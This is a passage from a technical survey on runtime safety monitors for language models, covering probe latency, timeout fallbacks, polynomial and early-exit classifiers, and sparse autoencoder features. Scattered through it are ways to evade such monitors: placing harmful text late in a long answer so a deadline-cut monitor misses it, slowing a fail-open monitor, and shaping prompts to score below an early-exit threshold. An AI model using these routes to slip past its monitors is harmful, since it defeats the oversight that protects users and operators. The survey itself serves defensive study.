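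Delay adds up faster when a monitor runs at every output token. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that a monitor reading selected layers of an 8-billion-parameter model added 2.33 milliseconds per token on an A800 GPU. Over 1,024 tokens, that increased the response time from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds, or by 12%. The test handled one request at a time, so it doesn't show how much the monitor would slow a busy server.

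A separate guard model that checks every token takes even more time and memory. In *Run One, Get Two* (2026), a guard the same size as the model that writes the text raised the time per token by 84% to 89% on an A6000 GPU and used about 2 GiB of extra memory with 8,000 tokens of text. For each token, a GPU has to read all of a model's weights from memory, and the guard has its own set. *Run One, Get Two* proposes checking the text with the writing model's own weights, so that the GPU can read them once for both tasks. This added only 3.5% to the time per token, and detection stayed within 1.5 points of the separate guard's. It took 60 microseconds longer per token than a probe on the model's activations, or 30 milliseconds over 500 tokens.

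### Reusing the drafting layer

Some models already run alongside a much smaller network. In speculative decoding, a small drafting layer predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions, so one pass can produce several tokens. The drafting layer makes its predictions using a cache of keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to draw information from earlier tokens. When a verification step ends, the cache for the text so far is still in the GPU's memory.

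Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, use that layer as a classifier. It normally takes two inputs, the main model's last-layer activation h and the embedding of the next token, which is the vector that the model looks up for it. Speculative Probing replaces the embedding with a learned vector e₁, known as a soft prompt:

a₁ = D(h, e₁), p = σ(w·a₁).

D is the drafting layer with its cache, w is a vector of weights, and p is the estimated probability of, for example, an unsafe prompt. Training adjusts only e₁ and w, which together contain 8,192 numbers on a model with activations of 4,096 numbers. The probe can also take further steps, a₂ = D(a₁, e₂) and so on, and compute p from the last one, although extra steps raised accuracy in only some of the tests. The probe writes its temporary entries to a scratch buffer that the software then discards, so they don't affect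 the next draft.

The cost of one verdict grows roughly as k(d² + nd), where k is the number of steps, d the length of an activation and n the number of tokens so far. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the production-style probe of Kramár and colleagues, which passes every token through a small network of width 100 and keeps the highest scores. Its cost grows as 100nd. With k = 1, d = 4,096 and n = 2,000, the two expressions are

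4,096² + 2,000 × 4,096 ≈ 25 million and 100 × 2,000 × 4,096 ≈ 819 million,

so Speculative Probing needs about a thirtieth of the computation. The formulas omit constant factors, and Zhang and colleagues give no timings. They put the marginal cost of each further classifier at under 1%, since all the classifiers can share one cache.

That comparison is for a single verdict on a finished text. A monitor that has to be ready at any moment needs a new verdict every few tokens, and the order can then reverse. The probe that keeps the highest scores can store them and process only the new token, which takes about 0.4 million operations. Speculative Probing has to rerun the drafting layer and attend to the whole text, which takes 17 to 25 million. By the same rough count, giving a verdict at every one of 2,000 tokens would take about fifty times as much compute with Speculative Probing, and the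 two methods would need equal compute at about one verdict every 50 tokens.

The method also needs a drafting layer to reuse. Qwen3.5 and the preview version of DeepSeek V4 come with one, and developers can train one for other models. Each new classifier needs thousands of labelled examples.

### Waiting for a verdict

Once a probe is running, the serving software has to decide whether text generation should wait for it. In Undercurrent, Khatri's library, the operator makes each probe either inline or asynchronous. When several inline probes run together, the delay they add per token is roughly

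Δ ≈ Σₑ mₑ (t_c + tₚ,ₑ),

where the sum covers all inline probes e, mₑ is the number of activations that probe e reads per token, t_c is the time to copy one activation to the CPU, and tₚ,ₑ is the time to score it.

Khatri's only speed tests used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on a laptop CPU. A small neural network probe took about 0.16 milliseconds per activation. Eight of these running inline added 1.28 milliseconds to a step of about 47 milliseconds, or 2.7%. Differences in overall speed were too small to distinguish from random variation.

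Khatri did not measure the overhead on a GPU, where it could be a much larger share of each step. Llama 3.1 8B needed about 7 milliseconds per token on Yu and colleagues' H100. If the eight probes still took 1.28 milliseconds there, they would add about 18% to the time per token. Undercurrent's version for vLLM also works only with CUDA graphs turned off, which itself slows the model.

By default, generation waits for an inline probe however long it takes. The operator can instead set a timeout, for example 250 milliseconds, and a fallback for when the probe takes longer or crashes. The fallback can either continue the response unchecked, which is called failing open, or abort it, which is called failing closed. Khatri considers failing open suitable for quality monitors, and failing closed suitable for safety checks where unchecked output would be worse than a truncated answer.

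A probe that fails open and times out at every token would add two minutes to a 500-token response. Undercurrent therefore has a circuit breaker, which counts consecutive timeouts and crashes across all requests. After five, it logs a warning, raises a flag and returns the probe to the default mode, in which generation waits for the probe however long it takes. As Khatri describes it, the breaker alerts staff to a slow probe but doesn't limit the delay, and it also turns off the rule that a timeout ends the response.

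A probe on one request can delay other requests, because vLLM processes many of them together. Each pass of the model produces the next token for every request still being written, so if the software pauses a pass until a probe finishes, the whole batch stops. With 32 requests in the batch, a single timeout of 250 milliseconds delays users by a combined 8 seconds. For busy servers, Khatri recommends either asynchronous probes or inline probes in the default mode. The default mode sets no limit on the wait, so it is only sensible there for probes that are reliably fast. Even when a probe raises an alarm quickly, the model writes at least one more token, because vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests.

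An asynchronous probe takes activations from a queue, which holds 32 by default, while the model continues writing. If the probe is too slow and the queue fills up, Undercurrent can discard the oldest activation in the queue, discard the newest, or make the model wait, depending on what the operator chose in advance. Khatri tested all three options with a queue of four and a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took per token.

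| When the queue is full | Activations scored, out of 1,008 | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the oldest | 479 | 20.6 |
| Discard the newest | 503 | 19.7 |
| Make the model wait | 1,008 | 9.9 |

Without a probe, the model generated 21.3 tokens per second. So the operator could lose either about half the activations or about half the speed. Losing half the activations might matter little for a probe that follows a trend over hundreds of tokens, but if the evidence is in a single token, the probe has roughly an even chance of never scoring it.

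### Missing a deadline

Suppose a server holds each finished answer for up to 50 milliseconds while a monitor checks it, but under heavy load the check takes 60. A contract monitor that computes one score from the whole answer has no score at the deadline, so the server applies its preset default and releases or blocks the answer. An interruptible monitor reads the answer in five parts, at 12 milliseconds each, and updates its verdict after each part. At the deadline, it has a verdict based on the first four parts.

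Whether that verdict is better than the default depends on its accuracy at the deadline and on how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose 1,000 answers miss the deadline and 100 of them are harmful. The penalty is 10 points for releasing a harmful answer and 1 point for blocking a harmless one. The table compares the two defaults with two interruptible monitors. At the deadline, both monitors have a false positive rate of 5%, but the better one has a recall of 60% and the worse one 10%.

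| At the deadline | Harmful answers released | Harmless answers blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Latest verdict, 60% recall | 40 | 45 | 445 |
| Latest verdict, 10% recall | 90 | 45 | 945 |

The better monitor beats both defaults. The worse one is still an improvement on failing open, but blocking everything would cost less. In general, let p be the share of harmful answers, H the cost of releasing one and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. With recall r and false positive rate f at the deadline, the latest verdict beats failing open if

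r·p·H > f·(1 − p)·C,

and it beats failing closed if

(1 − r)·p·H < (1 − f)·(1 − p)·C.

The values of p, r and f have to come from answers whose checks ran out of time, since these may differ from the rest of the traffic. The values can also change once attackers know about the deadline. For example, an attacker can bring recall at the deadline close to zero by getting the model to put the harmful passage in the last fifth of a long answer. If the monitor fails open, anyone who can slow it down can get past it. Failing closed prevents that, but someone who floods the server with requests can then make the monitor block harmless answers.

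An early verdict of "harmless" can be worse than no verdict if people mistake it for a finished check. Timeouts are visible in the logs, so staff can count them and examine them later, but a score of 0.2 based on four-fifths of an answer looks the same as one based on the whole answer. The operator can tell the two apart by storing with each score how much of the answer the monitor had read. Undercurrent already counts the activations each asynchronous probe has lost, which serves the same purpose.

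The monitor can also finish its check after the server has released the answer. If the user has only read the answer, staff can still act on a late alarm. But if the answer is a command that an agent carries out at once, such as a bank transfer, staff may not be able to undo it, so the operator has a stronger reason to hold the command until the check is complete.

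## Can one classifier give a usable verdict at every budget?

A server that cuts a monitor off at a deadline needs a classifier whose partial results already work as verdicts. Oldfield and colleagues built their truncated polynomial classifier for this purpose. It starts as a linear probe and adds up to four further terms, producing a score after each one. An operator can fix the number of terms for all traffic, or let the classifier add terms to a request until the score is clear.

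### Adding products to a linear probe

A linear probe gives each coordinate of an activation the same weight whatever the other coordinates are, so it works poorly when two things are harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The first, z₁, is high when a text is about poisons, and the second, z₂, is high when it asks for a recipe. A history of a poisoning case has the activation (2, 0), a request for a cake recipe has (0, 2), and a request for a poison recipe has (1, 1). The poison request is halfway between the other two, so every linear probe gives it a score halfway between theirs and cannot flag it without also flagging at least one of them.

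A polynomial can, because it also has weights for products of coordinates. At order two the score is

s = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + az₁² + bz₁z₂ + cz₂².

Let w₀ = −2, w₁ = w₂ = 1.5, a = c = −1 and b = 2. The new part is −z₁² + 2z₁z₂ − z₂², which equals −(z₁ − z₂)². It lowers the score of any text that is high on one coordinate and low on the other. The table gives the scores, with the probability σ(s) in brackets.

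| Prompt | Activation | Order one | Order two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | (0, 0) | −2 (0.12) | −2 (0.12) |
| History of a poisoning | (2, 0) | 1 (0.73) | −3 (0.05) |
| Cake recipe | (0, 2) | 1 (0.73) | −3 (0.05) |
| Poison recipe | (1, 1) | 1 (0.73) | 1 (0.73) |
| Toxicology textbook | (3, 0) | 2.5 (0.92) | −6.5 (0.002) |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags everything except small talk if it stops at order one. At order two it flags only the poison recipe.

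The general form, truncated after order n, is

Pₙ(z) = w₀ + z·w + Σₖ₌₂ⁿ (a weighted sum of all products of k coordinates).

Order three adds triples of coordinates, order four adds groups of four, and so on. The number of weights soon gets out of hand. An activation of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, has 5,376 coordinates. One weight for every pair would mean 29 million weights, and one for every triple 155 billion, more than five times as many as the model itself has. Oldfield and colleagues therefore restrict each term to a sum of powers:

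term k = Σᵣ₌₁ᴿ λᵣ (z·uᵣ)ᵏ

Each uᵣ is a direction, like the weight vector of a linear probe. The classifier computes z·uᵣ, raises it to the power k and multiplies it by the coefficient λᵣ. The toy example has a single direction, u = (1, −1), with λ = −1. Multiplying out the power still gives a weight for every pair or triple, but these weights can no longer vary independently. A small R restricts them severely. With one direction per term, the polynomial did not reliably beat a linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues recommend at least 32 directions and used 64.

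On Gemma, the linear probe has 5,376 weights and a constant, so 5,377 parameters. Each further order adds 64 directions and 64 coefficients:

64 × 5,376 + 64 = 344,128.

The full order-five polynomial therefore has 5,377 + 4 × 344,128 = 1,381,889 parameters. Using a different direction for each factor of a product, instead of the same one k times, would raise the count to 4.8 million and made little difference to accuracy in tests.

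The formula also gives the exact contribution of each pair of coordinates i and j to the order-two score, which is 2 Σᵣ λᵣ uᵢᵣ uⱼᵣ zᵢ zⱼ. In the toy example, this is +2 for the poison recipe. When Oldfield and colleagues gave Gemma a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the order-two score was 18.11. There were more than 14 million pairs, and those that raised the score most added about 0.005 each. This breakdown is faithful to the classifier, but Oldfield and colleagues concede that people cannot easily make sense of it.

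### Training one term at a time

If a developer trained all the terms together, only their total would have to be right, and the score after two terms could be useless. Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by training the orders in sequence. They fit the linear probe first and freeze it. Then they fit the second-order term to make the sum of the two as accurate as possible, freeze that as well, and continue up to order five. At order k, training minimises

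Lₖ = −(1/I) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)], with pᵢ = σ(Pₖ(zᵢ)),

where I is the number of training prompts and yᵢ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. A harmful prompt adds 0.11 to the sum if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1, so confident mistakes are expensive. Only the directions and coefficients of order k can change.

This makes the classifier a nested monitor. Its first-order version is exactly the linear probe the developer started with, and the developer can add a sixth order later without changing the first five. Oldfield and colleagues compared sequential training with training for the final score only, on all four language models they studied. The sequentially trained polynomials did well at every order, while the others were unreliable when truncated.

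Sequential training also limits how much harm a new term can do on the training prompts. Setting all its coefficients to zero would leave the score unchanged, so a well-fitted term should never increase the total error on those prompts, though it can increase the error on new ones.

### Stopping when the score is clear

In its second mode, the classifier decides for each prompt how many terms to compute. After each term it converts the score so far into a probability, and it continues only if

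τ < σ(s) < 1 − τ.

The operator chooses τ. At τ = 0.5 the band is empty, so every prompt stops at order one. At τ = 0 nearly every prompt goes through all five orders.

With τ = 0.2, small talk in the toy example scores 0.12 and exits at order one. The poisoning history and both recipes score 0.73, so they continue to order two, where the classifier clears the history and the cake recipe. The toxicology textbook scores 0.92 and also exits at order one, as a false alarm that the second-order term would have corrected. Lowering τ to 0.05 would send the textbook on to order two, but it would send small talk there too.

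On Gemma, Oldfield and colleagues found that fairly high values of τ gave about the same F1 as the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters in total than the linear probe. The difference is small relative to the size of the full polynomial, but each further term has 64 times as many parameters as the linear probe, so sending one prompt in 64 to order two doubles the average number of parameters used per prompt.

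Confidence is a reasonable guide here because the predicted probabilities were fairly well calibrated at every order. They differed from the actual probabilities by an average of less than one percentage point at order one and just under two at order five. However, these figures come from prompts similar to the training prompts, and an attacker only has to get a harmful prompt to score below τ on the linear probe.

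### How much do the later terms add?

The main tests used WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to trick a model. Oldfield and colleagues trained each classifier with five random seeds on each of four language models and averaged the results. They held back a fifth of the training prompts for validation and used them to choose between two layers of each model.

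They also trained two other classifiers for comparison. A bilinear probe scores only pairs of coordinates and has about as many parameters as one extra term of the polynomial. An early-exit MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network with a classifier, or exit, after each layer. Each exit computes a new score from the latest layer, whereas each new polynomial term adjusts the existing score. The exits are trained together rather than in sequence like the polynomial's terms. The MLP had the same number of parameters as the polynomial at each stopping point. The table shows F1 on the test prompts, with the early-exit MLP and the polynomial run to the end.

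| Language model | Linear probe | Bilinear probe | Early-exit MLP | Polynomial, order five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.39 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.24 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.31 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.84 | 84.48 |

The polynomial was more accurate than the early-exit MLP on all four models, by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. But it beat the linear probe by an average of only 0.9 points, and by almost nothing on Qwen, despite having four extra terms and 257 times as many parameters. Repeating the training five times shows how much the result depends on the random seed, but not how much it depends on the choice of test prompts. All five versions were tested on the same 1,700 prompts, so a difference of one percentage point is 17 prompts.

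With Qwen, order five raised F1 from 95.77 to 97.62 on the validation prompts, which came from the same pool as the training prompts. On the test prompts, it raised F1 by only 0.04 points. The extra terms had evidently fit patterns specific to the training pool.

On a second dataset, BeaverTails, the polynomial beat the linear probe by an average of 2.0 points and the bilinear probe beat it by 1.9, so pairwise terms alone gave most of the polynomial's gain. The BeaverTails labels describe a question together with its answer, so they are only a rough guide to whether the question is harmful. When Oldfield and colleagues extended a polynomial on Gemma to order ten, its F1 levelled off at the highest orders.

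Adding a term also does not reliably help. Oldfield and colleagues report that the F1 of both the polynomial and the MLPs often did not rise steadily with more computation, so even average performance improves only approximately monotonically. At layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the full polynomial scored slightly below the linear probe, 83.99 against 84.06. The choice of layer mattered more than the number of terms. On the same model, adding all four extra terms at layer 20 gained 0.7 points, while moving the linear probe from layer 20 to layer 10 gained 2.1.

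The best case for the later terms comes from ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 prompts of which about 7% are toxic. Classifiers trained on WildGuardMix and Gemma's activations gave these results without further training:

| | Recall | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 78.69% | 12.53% | 32.76% |
| Early-exit MLP | 82.79% | 10.07% | 38.95% |
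| Polynomial, order five | 82.24% | 7.99% | 44.40% |

The linear probe raised about 880 alarms, of which 290 were correct, and the polynomial raised about 680, of which 300 were correct. Raising the linear probe's threshold could not have produced the same result, because it would have reduced the probe's recall, which was already lower than the polynomial's. For a team that has to review the alarms, 200 fewer a day matters more than you would expect from the F1 figures on WildGuardMix. Some of the remaining false alarms reflect a difference in labelling standards. For instance, the classifiers flagged a request for bikini wallpapers, which ToxicChat labels harmless.

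The gain is larger than average for a few categories of harm, but for most prompts the polynomial finds little that the linear probe has not already found. A more elaborate classifier does not remove the problem of setting a threshold either. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested linear probes and small MLPs in nine cases where the language model had been updated. The MLP's AUROC changed by at most 0.008, so it ranked prompts about as well as before. But with its old threshold, its false positive rate was off target by a factor of two or more in seven of the nine cases, compared with eight for the linear probe. Resetting the threshold brought both classifiers' false positive rates within a factor of two of the target in all nine cases.

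The gains may be small because the tests are too easy. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) removed only the reasoning from a guard model that writes it out before each verdict, and accuracy did not fall. Na suggests that current benchmarks may not be hard enough for reasoning to improve accuracy. If so, a polynomial's later terms might be more useful on harder cases, but we can't tell from datasets on which a weighted sum already scores 88.

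### When does the saving matter?

A forward pass of Gemma 3 27B takes roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, or 27 billion. The full polynomial takes about 1.4 million, which is 0.005% of that, and runs only once per prompt, on the average of all the tokens' activations. For a 500-token prompt, it therefore adds about 0.00001% to the computation needed to process the prompt. Stopping after the linear term saves nearly all of that, but an operator with one such classifier has no reason to stop early, because capturing the activation and acting on the score will take longer than the arithmetic.

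The saving is noticeable only when there are many evaluations. For example, an operator running 200 classifiers for different kinds of misuse, each at five layers, would do 1,000 evaluations per token.

| Policy | Share of the forward pass |
|---|---|
| Linear terms only | 0.02% |
| All five orders every time | 5.1% |
| Early exit, with 2% of evaluations going through all five orders | 0.12% |

On a large service, 5% of the computing bill is a lot of money, and early exit would save nearly all of it. This estimate is optimistic for two reasons. First, a GPU processes many requests together, so when one stops early, the hardware it was using may sit idle until the others finish, unless the software regroups the requests. Second, Oldfield and colleagues trained their polynomials on averages over whole prompts, so a classifier for single tokens would need new training and tests.

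Averaging across positions may cause misses that adding terms to the polynomial can't fix. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Speculative Probing, inserted personal information into half of a set of long documents, each cut to 2,048 tokens, and trained several classifiers to detect it. A neural network with 8.4 million parameters that read one vector per document was right 72% of the time. Speculative Probing, with 8,200 trained parameters and access to every position, was right on all 100 test documents. A polynomial that reads one average vector would probably run into the same limit as the neural network, whatever its order.

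### Speculative Probing has to know its budget in advance

Speculative Probing also has a dial for compute, the number of times it runs the model's drafting layer before it gives a verdict. Zhang and colleagues tested one, two and five steps. In one task, the probe had to detect whether a user's request contradicted the system prompt. These are the percentages it got right:

| Language model | One step | Two steps | Five steps |
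|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 87.6 | 88.5 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 90.1 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.3 | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| MiniCPM4.1 8B | 77.4 | 75.5 | 78.3 |

The smallest model's row looks like a good performance profile, with a gain of 4.7 points from one step to five. On the 27-billion-parameter model, five steps did worse than one. The test had only 300 examples, so a score near 90% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and most of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. The other three tasks were to detect repetitive reasoning, reasoning that explores several approaches, and unsafe prompts in many languages. Averaged over all four tasks and all four models, accuracy was 82.1% with one step, 81.7% with two and 82.3% with five. One step was best in 7 of the 16 combinations of task and model. For unsafe prompts, five steps beat one by 1.4 to 2.0 points on all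 three Qwen models.

These are also three separate classifiers. Each has its own trained soft prompts and weight vector w, and computes a probability only from its last step's output. If the server interrupts the five-step version after three steps, the result is a vector, a₃, that no classifier was trained to use, so Speculative Probing is a contract algorithm.

An operator could run the three versions in turn, which would give verdicts after 1, 3 and 8 steps. Just before the eighth step ends, the best available verdict still comes from the two-step version, so the server has run for four times as long as that version needed, which is the worst-case factor from the theory of contract algorithms. It would take less compute to borrow the training method of Oldfield and colleagues, fitting the first soft prompt with its own weight vector, freezing both, and then fitting the second. Every step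 would then end in a usable verdict. But the averages vary so little with the number of steps that most operators would do just as well running only one.

### Guard models that stop partway

Stopping early saves far more compute when the monitor is a whole language model. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters does about 4 billion multiplications per token, and skipping a third of its layers saves about a thousand times as many multiplications per token as the full polynomial uses in total.

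*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) describes the usual rule for exiting early. After each layer, the software converts the activation into a probability for each possible label and stops at the first layer where the highest probability passes a threshold. Developers seldom retrain the whole model for this. According to *Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit* (2026), they more often train small classifiers on the unchanged model's intermediate layers and set the thresholds to meet a target for average compute. An average target does not cap the time for any single request, so a server with a hard deadline still needs a usable verdict from whatever layer the guard has reached.

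*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) tests how many layers a guard needs. Its guard, TACIT, reads the record of an agent's actions and classifies it as harmful or harmless. Probes on each of the 36 layers of Qwen3 4B improved up to layer 22, where macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes) reached 80.9. It fell to 79.0 at the last layer, so waiting for the later layers delayed the verdict and made it slightly worse. A more elaborate version that combines several layers scored 85.3 when it stopped at layer 22 and 86.2 when it used the full model. Removing the last 14 layers should save about 39% of the computation.

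TACIT stops at the same layer for every record, so it is a smaller guard with a fixed compute budget. The layer-by-layer results suggest an easy way to make it interruptible. Each layer already has its own probe, so an operator could keep them all, with almost no extra overhead, and use the one at the last layer reached when time runs out.

An exit that adapts to each input is harder to get right, as *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) found with a 28-layer classifier that was not built as a safety monitor. The classifier could exit only at layer 20, with a threshold set so that at most 1% of decisions would differ from those of the full model. On data like that used to set the threshold, it ran an average of 20.4 layers, which saved 27%. On public datasets, the exit rule was more cautious. No decisions changed, but the classifier ran an average of 26.3 layers, which saved only 6%. Adding exits did not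 help, since with three of them, at layers 16, 20 and 24, the classifier ran at least 24 layers on average even on familiar data.

An operator who plans capacity around the average compute used on familiar traffic could therefore run short when the traffic changes. An attacker could cause this deliberately by sending many prompts that keep the guard from reaching an early verdict, so that it has to run every layer.

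None of this saves much for a probe on the model serving the user, because that model has to run all its layers anyway to produce the next token. *ADTGuard* selects layers adaptively in this setting, using a detection module of 15.6 million parameters attached to an 8-billion-parameter model. Adaptive selection can improve the verdict, and a verdict from a middle layer can arrive a few milliseconds sooner.

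## Can interpretable features be read a few at a time?

An operator can stop a truncated polynomial after any order and still have a score, but a reviewer can't tell from the score what set off the alarm. The exact breakdown by pairs of neurons doesn't help much, because the pairs mean so little to people. For the nuclear bomb request, neuron 4830 raised the score in combination with neuron 2483 and lowered it in combination with neuron 1960, but nobody knows what neuron 4830 stands for. Oldfield and colleagues therefore suggest building polynomials on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. This would also leave fewer pairs to read. Any product with an inactive feature is zero, so a token with 40 active features has only 780 pairs to consider, compared with 14 million pairs of neurons.

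Readable features would let staff explain alarms. Staff could also combine features into rules, or drop a feature that keeps causing false alarms, without retraining the language model. But the operator has to compute the features and may have to accept a less accurate monitor.

### What a dictionary costs

To get the value of feature i, a sparse autoencoder applies the linear probe's formula to the activation h, with weights wᵢ and a constant bᵢ that belong to that feature:

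pᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ

Encoding one activation with 65,536 features takes as much arithmetic as running 65,536 linear probes, because the encoder computes a value for every feature before setting most of them to zero. A monitor can leave out the decoder. The table gives the resources needed per token at one layer of a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, with activations of 5,376 numbers and encoder weights of two bytes each.

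| Features computed | Multiply-adds | Share of the forward pass | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 thousand | 0.0002% | 0.1 MB |
| 1,000 | 5.4 million | 0.02% | 11 MB |
| 65,536 | 352 million | 1.3% | 0.7 GB |
| 1 million | 5.4 billion | 20% | 11 GB |

Whether an operator can compute ten features instead of the whole dictionary depends on how the encoder sets values to zero. Some encoders compare each value with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 2.5 and the "malware" feature has a value of 3, the feature is active regardless of the other features' values. Other encoders keep only the k largest values in the whole dictionary. With k = 2, a malware value of 3 is kept if the next largest values are 2 and 1, but set to zero if two other features have values of 5 and 4. The operator can't tell whether the malware feature is active without computing all 65,536 values.

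Developers can often replace the top-k rule with a threshold after training. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained a dictionary of about 512,000 features on a version of GPT-4o, keeping the top 64 for each token. They then replaced that rule with a single threshold, set so that an average of 64 features stayed active. Their classifiers did about as well without the threshold, using each feature's maximum raw value pᵢ over the text, so the top-k rule seems unnecessary for detection.

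To choose which features to keep, Tillman and Mossing averaged each feature over the harmful training examples and over the harmless ones, and ranked the features by the difference. This requires the full dictionary, but only once, before deployment. They found that keeping about 1,000 features worked best, though the exact number mattered little. For harassment, with the most training data, ten features were competitive.

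These results are nearly a performance profile for features, but Tillman and Mossing fitted new weights for each number of features. A 1,000-feature classifier would produce a usable result after ten features only if the developer had trained it in stages, like the polynomials. However, there is little reason to stop early, because using all 1,000 takes only 0.02% of the compute of a forward pass.

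### Putting the general features first

Ranking features by task requires labelled examples of the harm. If the dictionary were already in a useful order, an operator could read the first few thousand features of any text and get a rough description of it, including harms nobody had anticipated.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, built such a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. It has 65,536 features, and its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 each form a smaller dictionary that has to work alone. Leaving out a small auxiliary term, training minimises

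L = Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²,

where ĥₘ is the activation as rebuilt from the first m features and the sum covers the five sizes. Feature 100 contributes to all five attempts to rebuild the activation and feature 60,000 to only one, so training pushes general concepts to the front and leaves specific ones for later. At run time the encoder uses a fixed threshold, so the first 2,048 features have the same values whether or not the server computes the rest. For activations of 5,376 numbers, these would take 0.04% of a forward pass.

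The nesting also reduces a fault called feature absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a feature that was active on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a larger ordinary dictionary, "Lily" had its own feature, and the general feature no longer responded to that name. A "malware" feature with this fault would miss one variety of malware, and a reader could not tell this from its label. In a test on the first letters of words, with an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested dictionary and 0.49 for an ordinary one. However, the nested dictionary explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the ordinary one, and took about 50% longer to train.

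Bussmann and colleagues ran their classification tests on the whole dictionary, so they did not measure detection at each prefix length. They tested prefixes of a second dictionary, of 36,864 features, only on how well they rebuilt activations and how much the language model's predictions suffered when it used the rebuilt versions. Separately trained dictionaries of the same sizes as the prefixes explained more of the variance, but the difference in their effect on the model's predictions shrank as the prefixes grew. These results are weak evidence about detection because, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post on a large comparison of features with ordinary probes, success at rebuilding activations may be a poor guide to success at other tasks.

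Short prefixes may also miss dangerous requests. If general concepts come first, the first 2,048 features might include "chemistry" while "nerve agents" is near the end. An operator who already knows that feature 50,000 means "nerve agents" can compute it alone, without relying on the order. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training doesn't guarantee that the same useful features reappear in another run, so staff might have to identify them again after retraining.

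### Extracting features one by one

An encoder can also choose the order afresh for each activation. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) does this with matching pursuit, a method from signal processing. The encoder finds the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and searches again in what is left, called the residual. If r is the residual and dⱼ the direction of feature j, with length 1, each step computes

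aⱼ = r·dⱼ for the feature with the largest r·dⱼ, then replaces r with r − aⱼdⱼ.

A top-k encoder, by contrast, picks all its features at once from the original activation, as *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains.

Suppose the activation is (4, 3) and the dictionary has three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, 1). Their dot products with the activation are 4, 4.8 and 3, so the encoder picks d₂. Subtracting 4.8d₂ from the activation leaves a residual of (1.12, −0.84), which reduces the length from 5 to 1.4. The dot products with this residual are 1.12, 0 and −0.84, so the encoder picks d₁ next, which reduces the length to 0.84.

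Each step of matching pursuit reduces the squared length of the residual by aⱼ², the square of the added feature's coefficient, so the reconstruction can't get worse for any input. The program can also measure the residual as it runs. Zilberstein calls these properties monotonicity and recognisable quality, and monitors normally lack them. In tests on four vision models, the reconstruction improved with every added feature, while reconstructions from top-k autoencoders could get worse when k differed from its training value.

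But the residual measures only the quality of the reconstruction, so a small one doesn't mean that the verdict is right. In the example, an ordinary encoder with the same directions would give d₃ a value of 3. Matching pursuit never selects it, because d₂ overlaps with it and has already accounted for that part of the activation. If d₃ stands for explosives, the method may have removed a false signal caused by the overlap, or it may have hidden a real one. *From Flat to Hierarchical* has no results on detecting harmful text, and its main tests use artificial data and vision models.

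Finding even the first feature takes 352 million multiply-adds, the same as running an ordinary encoder with 65,536 features, because the encoder has to compare the activation with the entire dictionary to find the best match. Repeating the search for 40 features would take about half as much compute as a forward pass. An engineer could avoid the repetition by storing the overlap between every pair of features in advance, but that table would have 4.3 billion entries. Matching pursuit is therefore better suited to giving an analyst a short description of one activation than to checking every token on a server.

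### Are features better detectors than plain probes?

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that features can work as detectors. In this preliminary work at Anthropic, classifiers on features slightly outperformed linear probes on one dataset. The researchers took each feature's maximum activation over all tokens and trained the autoencoder partly on data relevant to the task.

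Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using activations from Gemma 2 9B on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from identifying front-page headlines to judging grammar. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary kinds of classifier, picked again with feature-based classifiers added to the options, and compared the two picks on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a feature-based classifier for 14 datasets, and adding these classifiers to the options slightly lowered the average AUROC. Adding them also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or when one class was rare. In direct comparisons with a linear probe, feature-based classifiers didn't help when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

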